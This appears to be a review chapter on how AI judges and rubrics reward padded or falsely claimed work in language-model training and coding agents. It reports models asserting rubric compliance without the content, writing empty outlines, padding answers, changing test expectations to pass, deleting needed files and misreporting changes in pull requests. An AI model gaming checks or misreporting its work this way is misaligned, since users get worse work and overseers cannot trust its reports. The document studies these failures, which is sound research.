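An AI judge with a rubric can still favor longer work, though it should be less swayed by length than a reviewer who gives an overall verdict, because each point goes to something specific. Most criteria are met by including something in the answer or report, and a longer one has more chances to include it. The rubric suggested earlier for the leap-day repair gives two points for new tests but has no criterion for whether the program needed fourteen more of them, so the padded version beats the plain one by two points although it is worth less to the user.

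### What rubrics count

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The table breaks down these results and shows how often a model satisfied each kind of criterion before and after training on such rubrics.

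| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
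| Correctness, which the judge must verify | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The imbalance exists because rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should include, but can hardly list every way an answer might be false, padded or irrelevant.

The model in the table is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical questions with GRPO. The training judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92% of criteria. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the panel compared answers from before and after training, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts if it was given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% if it wasn't.

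When the panel rated answers without the rubric, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but conciseness fell from 5.7 to 2.8, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8, factual correctness from 4.9 to 4.0 and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9. Safety fell slightly, from 5.8 to 5.6, even though the model now satisfied more than twice as many of the criteria that ask for safety disclaimers. The model seems to make more factual errors because it makes more claims. When its answer to a given question satisfied more of the criteria that reward content, the answer tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher.

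These ratings come from AI models. When judging without a rubric, the models were told to score conciseness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A judge not told to rank answers this way might have scored the trained model higher. The drop in quality also varied with the questions. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

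A stronger training judge helps, up to a point. In medicine, overall quality fell about twice as far when GPT-4o-mini did the judging as it did with the stronger judge. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that covered the right topic without making the right claim. But even a judge that applies every criterion correctly will credit unnecessary content if the rubric asks for it.

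It is hard to say whether this is overjustification, because rubric scores and quality ratings use different scales. If both are crudely rescaled to run from 0 to 1, quality falls from 0.65 for the untrained model to 0.48 for the trained one, while the rubric score rises from 0.29 to 0.43. The rubric score is then too low by 0.36 on average for the untrained model and by only 0.05 for the trained one, which, together with the fall in quality, points to overjustification. But a perfect rubric score may not mean the same as a quality rating of 7. If 0.29 is what a decent answer to these questions gets, the rubric score is accurate for the untrained model and too high for the trained one, which points to deceptive inflation instead.

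### Claiming to have met the criteria

A judge can also give credit for content that isn't in the answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small models in two stages to answer science questions. First, the small models learned to imitate example answers written by a larger model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the small models' own answers, with the language model Qwen3-32B as the judge.

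As this second stage went on, the model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the required content was missing. Asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, it replied that the derivation was there, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks, while a model trained by another method supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648.

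After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged three-quarters of the answers. The researchers told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers, giving no credit for claims alone and quoting the text that satisfied each content criterion.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the larger model's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
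| Guidance on the small model's own answers | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

In the second method, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the answers used for imitation may have contained some claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified because the judge accepted them.

Telling the larger model to write a complete answer, instead of maximising the score, led to a different shortcut. The small model began to write outlines with instructions to discuss a point or provide an example, but without the discussion or example itself. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of answers as such outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

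Most of the undeserved credit disappeared once the judge had better instructions. In the run with false claims, the new instructions alone brought the score down to 0.422, and a script that checked the quotations lowered it only a little further. So the judge could usually distinguish a claim from a derivation, but had not been instructed to do so originally. Similarly, a judge at Mohammadi's simulated support desk caught many more faults when told to check each step. However, checking each step did not reliably catch problems in the final message. When Mohammadi added four different invented promises to replies to customers, the judge that checked every step always flagged one of these promises, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs.

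A false claim of compliance is deceptive inflation. If we treat the regraded score as the true value, the judge overrated the claiming model by 0.43 on average. The natural reference policy is one that writes the same answers without the claims, since its apparent return would be lower and the judge would overestimate it less. The model from the second method would not work as the reference, because deceptive inflation requires a rise in apparent return and that model's original score was higher than the claiming model's.

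A true claim can be overjustification. Suppose half of a model's answers contain the derivation the user wanted, worth 10 points, and half contain nothing of value. The judge has trouble following the derivations and values them at 7. The model then adds a paragraph to every answer saying that the derivation is complete. Having to read it lowers each answer's true value by 1 point, and the judge now values every answer at 9. In the answers with a derivation, the judge's underestimation falls from 3 points to 0 and the true value falls from 10 to 9, so the paragraph is overjustification. In the others, its overestimation rises from 0 to 10, so the same policy also produces deceptive inflation.

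### How extra advice buys back a missed decision

Even a judge that assesses every criterion correctly can give the worse answer a higher score, because most rubrics add up the points. Suppose a parent asks about a feverish baby who needs urgent care, and the rubric gives five points for saying so and one point for each of ten pieces of advice, including three warning signs to watch for. An answer that recommends urgent care and lists the three warning signs earns 8 of 15 points. An answer that gives all ten pieces of advice but never mentions urgent care earns 10.

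*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this problem in a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical rubrics. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, the kind of score that training improves. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When the training reward added up rubric points, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which asks that the referral not be buried in text.

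The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, high-risk test added 0.3, and deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the needless test and the missing advice had no meaningful effect on the reward.

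One remedy is to group related criteria and award a group's points only when an answer meets all of them. In the invented example, urgent care and the three warning signs could form a group worth 8 points, and the other seven pieces of advice a group worth 7. The answer that recommends urgent care still earns 8, but the other answer drops to 7. Grouping also makes the value of adding one item depend on the rest of its group. If the other three items in the first group each appear 90% of the time, independently of one another, adding the fourth gains 8 × 0.9³ = 5.8 points on average. If they each appear 20% of the time, it gains only 0.06.

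| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, with a shorter answer limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and asking the judge for one overall score on the whole checklist recovered slightly more. The shorter limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost no appropriateness. This is limited evidence against length as a cause, because ordinary training had made the answers four times as long, so the shortened ones were still more than twice the original length. But length cannot be the whole problem, because the model in the last row wrote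 9,800 characters on average, more than three times as much as the untrained model, and its answers were still more appropriate than those of the model with the shorter limit.

The last row is the study's own method, which rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a failure clause. If a response meets the clause's condition, such as delaying urgent care, it loses all the group's points. Under this reward, recommending the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. But appropriateness stayed well below the untrained model's, because points are still added across groups, so including more material can still raise the score. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed the decline in their experiment to missing penalties. The partial recovery from grouping shows that the way points are added up matters too, but missing penalties could still explain much of the decline.

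The harm also depends on the rubric's criteria. In tests across four fields, adding up rubric points reduced appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Science criteria often require a derivation, so naming the right concept is not enough.

Adding extra advice to a sound decision can be overjustification if the summed score undervalues a brief, correct answer and the additions recover the missing points but make the answer worse for the reader. If the advice makes up for a missing decision, the summed score overrates the answer, and the failure is deceptive inflation.

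### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric also lets a model learn stock phrases and layouts that satisfy the same criteria every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to prevent this by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step. A bulleted summary that satisfies "well-organized" earns credit only on the steps where that criterion counts. The grader uses the same reduced rubric for all answers to the same question, so their scores remain comparable.

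They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. In ordinary training on medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table compares ordinary training of the largest model with training that ignored about half the criteria. Over-credited criteria are those the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected.

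| Training | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Over-credited criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, half ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, half ignored | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Across the three model sizes, dropout raised late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but scores still declined. With dropout, the largest model lost 16.4 points on science between its best score and step 600, compared with 21.5 in ordinary training. A developer able to consult the stronger judge regularly would gain more by stopping ordinary training near its peak than by continuing with dropout to step 600. Ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none, and so did a method that gave more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers.

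Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together, so that both are removed half the time.

Dropout does little about the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because a random half of a rubric that mostly rewards content will usually do the same. Yang and colleagues' analysis shows that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, random removal preserves the average incentive up to a constant factor and adds noise. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which may be why stock phrases become less rewarding. The stronger judge also graded with rubrics, so its higher scores are not evidence that the answers contained less padding.

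### Judges of agent runs

Agents can show diligence through their actions as well as their words. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested judges on pairs of agent trajectories and describe an "effort bias". When a request needed no tool, or needed one the agent didn't have, judges often marked down a direct answer and rewarded needless tool calls. When a call failed, judges also tended to reward a retry, even if it repeated the same call exactly. The researchers noticed these patterns while reading the judges' mistakes and did not count how often they occurred. The best judge chose the better run in 75.6% of pairs about irrelevant or unavailable tools, but its error rate does not measure effort bias, because some of the worse runs in those pairs had other faults, such as invented tool results.

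In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) designed a more direct test, which appends redundant, repeated steps to a correct run and counts how often a judge prefers the longer version. KC reports no results from this test on agent runs, only results on written answers, where a small judge preferred a version padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of comparisons in English and 25% in Hindi. These percentages rest on only ten original answers per language, and a repeated sentence is much easier to recognise as padding than an extra check that looks sensible. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that AI judges favoured longer responses in spoken dialogue more strongly than people did.

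A judge that tries to penalise wasted steps must first recognise them. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that language models struggle to tell redundant attempts from acceptable exploration or from a search that has to be exhaustive. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), AI judges of code give too much credit for clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the program runs. One judge failed an agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's own account of its progress can also sway an AI judge.

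Like the biased reviewer described earlier, a judge that sees the whole run and still rewards a pointless retry overrates the run. An agent that learns to retry to win its approval therefore shows deceptive inflation. Overjustification is more likely when the judge sees only the report and reasonably takes an extra check as evidence that the work is sound.

In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), AI judges of agents that used websites and computers generally became more accurate as the runs grew longer. Most long runs had failed, often because the agent had wandered far from its task, which the judges could easily detect. Long runs may be harder to judge when the agent is capable enough to succeed after many steps, because length is then a weaker sign of failure.

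## Do agents' extra checks and long reports improve the work?

The padded leap-day repair came with fourteen extra tests and a two-page account. The tests were a waste because the repair already worked, but that wasn't certain until they ran, and in another program one of them might have exposed a mistake. Extra checking makes the work worse only if the effort it takes outweighs the benefit of catching the faults it finds. Several research groups have measured how often agents' checks catch anything, but fewer have measured whether long reports help readers.

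### Tests that agents write for themselves

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark checks each repair with its own tests. All six models ran in the same simple agent software, with instructions that recommended testing edge cases but let the models choose whether and how to do it.

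| Model | Issues solved | Attempts with new test files | Test files in those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.7 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and came within three points of the best model. This doesn't show that tests are useless, because the models in the table differ in many other ways. Agents also ran their new tests more often on issues they failed to solve (6.5 times on average, against 4.8 on issues they solved), but that doesn't show tests are useless either, since harder issues probably call for more testing.

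Agents did much of this testing to investigate the program. On issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per issue that printed a value and 5 that checked one. Printing a value can help the agent understand the program, but does not test whether the value is correct. For every model, more than half of the checks compared the output with one exact expected value, so they were reliable only if the agent expected the right value.

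The researchers then changed the instructions. They told two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none, and gave them the same 500 issues.

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
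| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

GPT-5.2 started writing tests on 93% of the issues but solved the same number as before, with 27 newly solved issues offsetting 27 that it no longer solved. Each model tried each issue only once under each instruction, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro already wrote tests on most issues, so its instruction made less difference, and neither its success rate nor its token use changed significantly.

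None of the four changes in the number of issues solved was statistically significant, but the tests may still have had an effect. Kimi and DeepSeek together solved 595 of 1,000 issues without new test files and 617 with them. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28. For Kimi, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code, so the experiment tested only the effect of writing new test files, not of checking in general.

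If Kimi's loss of 13 solutions is real, its tests used an extra 164 million input tokens to gain 13 repairs, or 12.6 million for each. That is about twelve times what Kimi used per solved issue overall. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for a later Kimi model. At those prices, each extra repair would cost between about $3 and $13, depending on how much of the input the provider had already stored. Most companies would pay that for a repair that works. But if the loss was due to chance, the tests roughly doubled the number of tokens with no benefit to the user.

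### Going over an answer again

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also check their work more often than they correct it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight of these models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find each point where a model reached a possible answer, and defined reflection as everything the model wrote after the first one.

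More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, reflection used 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easier problems, where they had less to correct.

Kang and colleagues tried stopping the models' reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared. This cut token use by 24.5% but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%, about as much as reflection had added. So most of the reflections were redundant, but it was hard to tell in advance which ones.

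Reflection has another benefit, which appears only in training. The researchers trained two small models on worked solutions that stopped at the first candidate answer, and then on solutions that continued to the sixth, with the same total number of tokens. The longer solutions made the models about 4 points more accurate. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from correcting mistakes. A model can therefore pick up a habit of rechecking from training data that made it better at mathematics, even if no reviewer rewarded the rechecking. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may benefit more from rechecking their answers.

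### Rechecking one's own work and independent review

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of ways to get agents to check their work. They tried 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Without these designs, the agents solved 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each group of designs, the table gives the range of average gains in percentage points and the cost compared with the ordinary agent.

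| Design | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to check the work | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–1.08× |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–1.12× |
| Self-check when the agent tries to finish | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.76× when the software rejects the work |
| Review by a separate model | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.25× |

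Agents sometimes seem to check too little. Without reminders, the agents ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited a file. Reminding them to check raised average success in most cases. They also produced fewer output tokens overall, perhaps because they caught mistakes before building on them.

Self-checking at the end was less reliable. The most resource-intensive form rejected whatever the agent submitted and told it to keep working. A milder form, which asked the agent to inspect its changes, raised Qwen3.8-Max's success rate on Terminal-Bench by 10.7 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 8.3. Some of that spread is noise, because there were only about 30 tasks with three attempts at each, but the logs also include cases where a check did damage. In one task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a system that published web pages from a repository. When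 asked to recheck its work, it published some test content, left it there and failed. Qwen3.7-Max failed the same task after being told at the start to check its work. It deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also deleted a script the system needed. Both models passed without the extra prompting.

Other checks ran correctly but tested the wrong thing, so they made the report look thorough without catching the fault. After a reminder, one agent confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked forbidden word substitutions. Another confirmed that a database query returned the right output but did not notice that the query was too slow.

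In the independent reviews, a separate model received the task and the agent's changes, and sometimes the whole trajectory. This reviewer could run its own checks but could not change the work, and it returned its findings for the agent to act on. In one case, an agent had written a search pattern for dates in a log and tested it successfully. The reviewer tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern failed to match it. The agent had assumed a fixed order, so it had not tested any other. In another case, an agent had translated a program from the older language COBOL, and its own comparisons all passed. The reviewer tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the translation produced a minus sign that the original would have left out.

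This suggests that an independent check is worth more than another self-check because the agent's tests tend to rely on the same assumptions as its code. The experiment does not fully establish that explanation. The reviewer was always Qwen3.7-Plus, so some of the benefit may have come from using a different model, not just from starting afresh. The review's accuracy advantage was also small on SWE-bench, where the best self-check gained 6.2 points and the best review gained 6.6, but the review cost about a third less.

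Giving the reviewer the whole trajectory improved results on Terminal-Bench, made no clear difference on SWE-bench and worsened them on a set of visual tasks, such as building a playable game. It also raised the reviewer's cost on the two coding benchmarks by 29% to 43%.

### Checking a few steps

Extra checking can also improve an agent's work when it is done rarely. In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each action a coding agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent generated alternatives and the small model picked the best. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent.

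| Steps at which the agent compared alternatives | Issues solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.47% | 1.00× |
| 3.43%, selected by the trained model | 77.20% | 1.09× |
| All, with a small untrained model choosing | 76.40% | 2.26× |
| All, with the agent's own model choosing | 75.27% | 3.35× |

The gain of 1.73 points is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Zou and colleagues found a similar gain with a second agent, from 72.60% to 74.27%, so chance is a less likely explanation. Their cost figures count the small model as free to run, so the real costs would be slightly higher.

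Comparing alternatives at every step seems to waste money and sometimes does harm. On a harder subset of 202 issues, one version of the small model solved 72.3% when it intervened at about one step in 200 and 67.2% when it intervened at every step. In a preliminary trial on all 500 issues, the agent solved 76.6% with intervention only as it was finishing and 75.0% with intervention at every fifth step, although each figure comes from a single run. Zhang and colleagues had poor results from checks near the end, but they asked the agent to review finished work, while Zou and colleagues had a model choose between several possible next actions.

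### Tests that share the mistake

Even a long and honest series of passing tests can be poor evidence that the work is right. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested six models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of 926 submissions, 249 failed an independent evaluation. The researchers used AI judges to work out why the agents' own checks had missed the errors, allowing for several weaknesses per submission.

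| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Share of failed submissions |
|---|---|
| Left out relevant cases or outputs | 73.1% |
| Tested only general properties of the result | 70.3% |
| Shared an error or unchecked assumption with the code | 28.5% |
| Changed the test, or its meaning, to fit the result | 12.0% |
| Changed the code after the last test | 6.0% |
| Allowed too large an error | 4.4% |

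In one of the cases with a shared error, Kimi K3 misread what a material property meant, then used the same misreading to calculate its tests' expected results. The tests passed, but the code failed four of the five independent checks. More tests based on that misreading would not have caught the error. Likewise, an agent that mistakenly believes 2100 will be a leap year can repair a calendar program and write fourteen tests that all repeat the error.

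Other agents' tests had worse flaws than a repeated mistake. On a related task, Kimi K3 had the correct expected value, saw that its code gave a different result and changed the expected value to match. GPT-5.6 Luna's test allowed an error larger than the movement the program was supposed to calculate, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

The study covers only failures, so it does not show how often agents with equally weak checks hand in correct code. The first three AI judges also disagreed on 145 of the 249 cases, so those cases went to a fourth. Still, the results show that a reviewer may learn little from a line like "all tests pass". One of the two systems accepted a submission only if the agent's latest run had ended without an error, so all 146 failed submissions from that system had met this condition. A reviewer who gave them credit for it would have overrated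 them. An agent that learned to earn such credit with weak tests would be showing deceptive inflation, even if it reported every test truthfully.

Hamdi and colleagues then split the work between two agents. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the task description without seeing the code. The researchers estimated that the pair had an 88.8% chance of succeeding on all three attempts at a task, compared with 78.8% for Claude Opus 5, the best agent working alone. The comparison is not quite fair, because they did not run Astra or Fable alone as an agent with the same budget. The result does fit with what Zhang and colleagues found about independent review.

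### How long agents' reports are

Most of the measurements of agents' reports come from GitHub, where developers share code. When an agent finishes a change there, it opens a pull request containing the proposed change and a written description. A project maintainer then merges or rejects the change.

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without it. The median description was 355 words with Claude Code and 56 without. In a sample of merged requests, 19% of the Claude Code requests added or changed tests, compared with 5% of the others, and 22% changed documentation, compared with 14%. Maintainers accepted 84% of the Claude Code requests and 91% of the others. They merged similar shares of the accepted requests without revision, 55% and 59%. The longer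 descriptions were therefore not associated with higher rates of acceptance or of merging without revision. But the developers may have given Claude Code different work, and the extra words may have been useful to someone who had not written the code.

Agents differ in how much they write. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make programs faster, found that OpenAI's Codex wrote descriptions of about 40 words, while GitHub Copilot and Devin wrote between 250 and 400. Across all the agents, rejected requests had much longer descriptions than merged ones, 271 words against 97. That difference disappears when the study compares requests from the same agent, so it doesn't show that maintainers dislike long descriptions. The agents that write more also face more independent reviewers. Codex opens requests under the account of the person using it,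 who usually merges them, while Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so someone else has to decide.

The same problem affects a larger study. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests from five agents and found that those with well-structured descriptions got faster decisions. But only Codex often used headings and lists. Its users merged 83% of its requests, and the median request was open for about a minute. Few people can review a change in a minute, so most of these users had probably either looked at the work beforehand or not looked at it closely. Copilot's requests stayed open for a median of 13 hours, and maintainers merged 43% of them.

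Agents also write documents that perhaps nobody asked for. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) found that 41.5% of 33,097 pull requests by agents changed documentation. They also examined 557 recorded coding sessions, in which working notes such as plans and logs of checks accounted for 26% of the agents' actions to write or edit documents. The agents wrote such notes 367 times and opened or searched for them 382 times, so at least some of the notes had a use. Gao and Chen did not assess whether any of the documents were unnecessary.

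All of these are outside studies of public records. They measure how much the agents write, but they can't show whether reviewers' scores in training cause them to write that much.

### What the reports leave out

A report can be long and still omit what its reader needs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* with 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record answered 92.7% correctly, compared with 52.0% for readers who had only what the agent told the user. The agents could answer 93.6% of the questions when asked, so they had the information but had not reported it. The gap between the two groups was still 35 points at the end of 30 repairs that the researchers had verified.

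The largest group of missing answers concerned things the reports mentioned in too little detail. This complicates the case against long reports, because shortening them all would probably leave readers with even less of the detail they needed.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found something similar in 5,851 real sessions. The agent's report referred to about one action in eleven. A summary should leave out most of what happened, but the reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction, where the reader had more reason to want details. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

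Agents sometimes claim more in their reports than their checks support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin by connecting it to a stand-in for the real program. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. In another case, an agent cut the output of a code-checking tool down to a line that gave the number of files checked, 236, but not what the tool had found. The paper also notes that under current guidance, agents are already supposed to report the commands they ran and the results, so some of the length of these reports comes from following instructions.

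Plainly false descriptions of code changes seem to be rare. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) used a simple formula to compare descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests and flagged 1.7% as badly matched. In a sample that people had labelled, about a quarter of the formula's flags were wrong, and it missed 45% of the bad matches. The researchers then classified 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly inaccurate. In 45% of these, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22% it understated what it had changed.

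Agents also seem to be better at describing details than at summarizing. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual steps of a change more accurately than people did but were worse at summarizing the whole pull request, which is a problem for a maintainer who reads only the summary.

A good pull request description is worth reading. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) studied 80,000 pull requests in 156 projects. Developers valued explanations of a change's purpose and its code, partly as a record for later. The best predictor of acceptance was whether the author said what kind of feedback they wanted, which can be done in one sentence.

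### What reviewing costs

There is little direct evidence on reviewers' time, and the indirect evidence conflicts. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests attracted more comments than people's but merged sooner, though the differences were too small to matter much. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests spent less time in review and drew fewer comments, even per line of code.

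Less time in review does not necessarily mean less work for the reviewer. The last of these studies also found that the only person to examine an agent's request was most often the person who had asked for it. A second reviewer would have added time, but many of these changes never had one.

Gong and colleagues come closest to measuring how much time bad descriptions waste. Badly matched requests that maintainers eventually merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for the rest, which the researchers describe as around 40 wasted hours per request. But these are times from opening to merging, and a request may spend most of that time waiting for someone to look at it. The difference also depends on the mix of agents. Among Copilot's merged requests, the badly matched ones were merged faster, in 24 hours instead of 70, although there were only eight of them.

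*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers how they divide their time. When the author was an AI, writing feedback ranked lower among their activities and coordinating with other people ranked slightly higher. These rankings can't show whether total hours went up or down.

None of these studies timed reviewers reading long and short descriptions of the same change, but the extra reading probably takes a modest amount of time. At 250 words a minute, the median Claude Code description takes about 85 seconds to read, and the median one written without it takes 13. A maintainer who reads twenty a day would spend 24 more minutes on the longer descriptions. The extra tests and documents could take more time, because someone has to keep them up to date for as long as the project lasts, but the studies that counted them did not follow them after the merge.

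## How can one tell whether reviewers caused the display?

A coding agent that reruns passing tests three more times may have learned from reviewers to look thorough. It may also be copying human programmers, following an instruction to test, or guarding against a possible mistake. The definition of overjustification doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it doesn't depend on how the behavior arose. To show that reviewers caused the reruns, researchers have to change what reviewers see during training and find that the reruns change too.

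### Other reasons for an idle check

Language models first learn from human writing, in which people hesitate, explain themselves and check their work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet been through reinforcement learning. It already wrote things like "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the same model after reinforcement learning, did this more often, though not always with better accuracy. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify a habit the model already had.

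Instructions also affect how often a model writes tests. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote them until Chen, Peng and colleagues told it to. But all six models in that study started with the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain why some wrote far more tests than others.

The arithmetic of the training algorithm can also lengthen output. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO divides each answer's advantage (its score relative to the group) by the answer's length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less, and wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the spread of rewards, wrong answers stopped getting longer.

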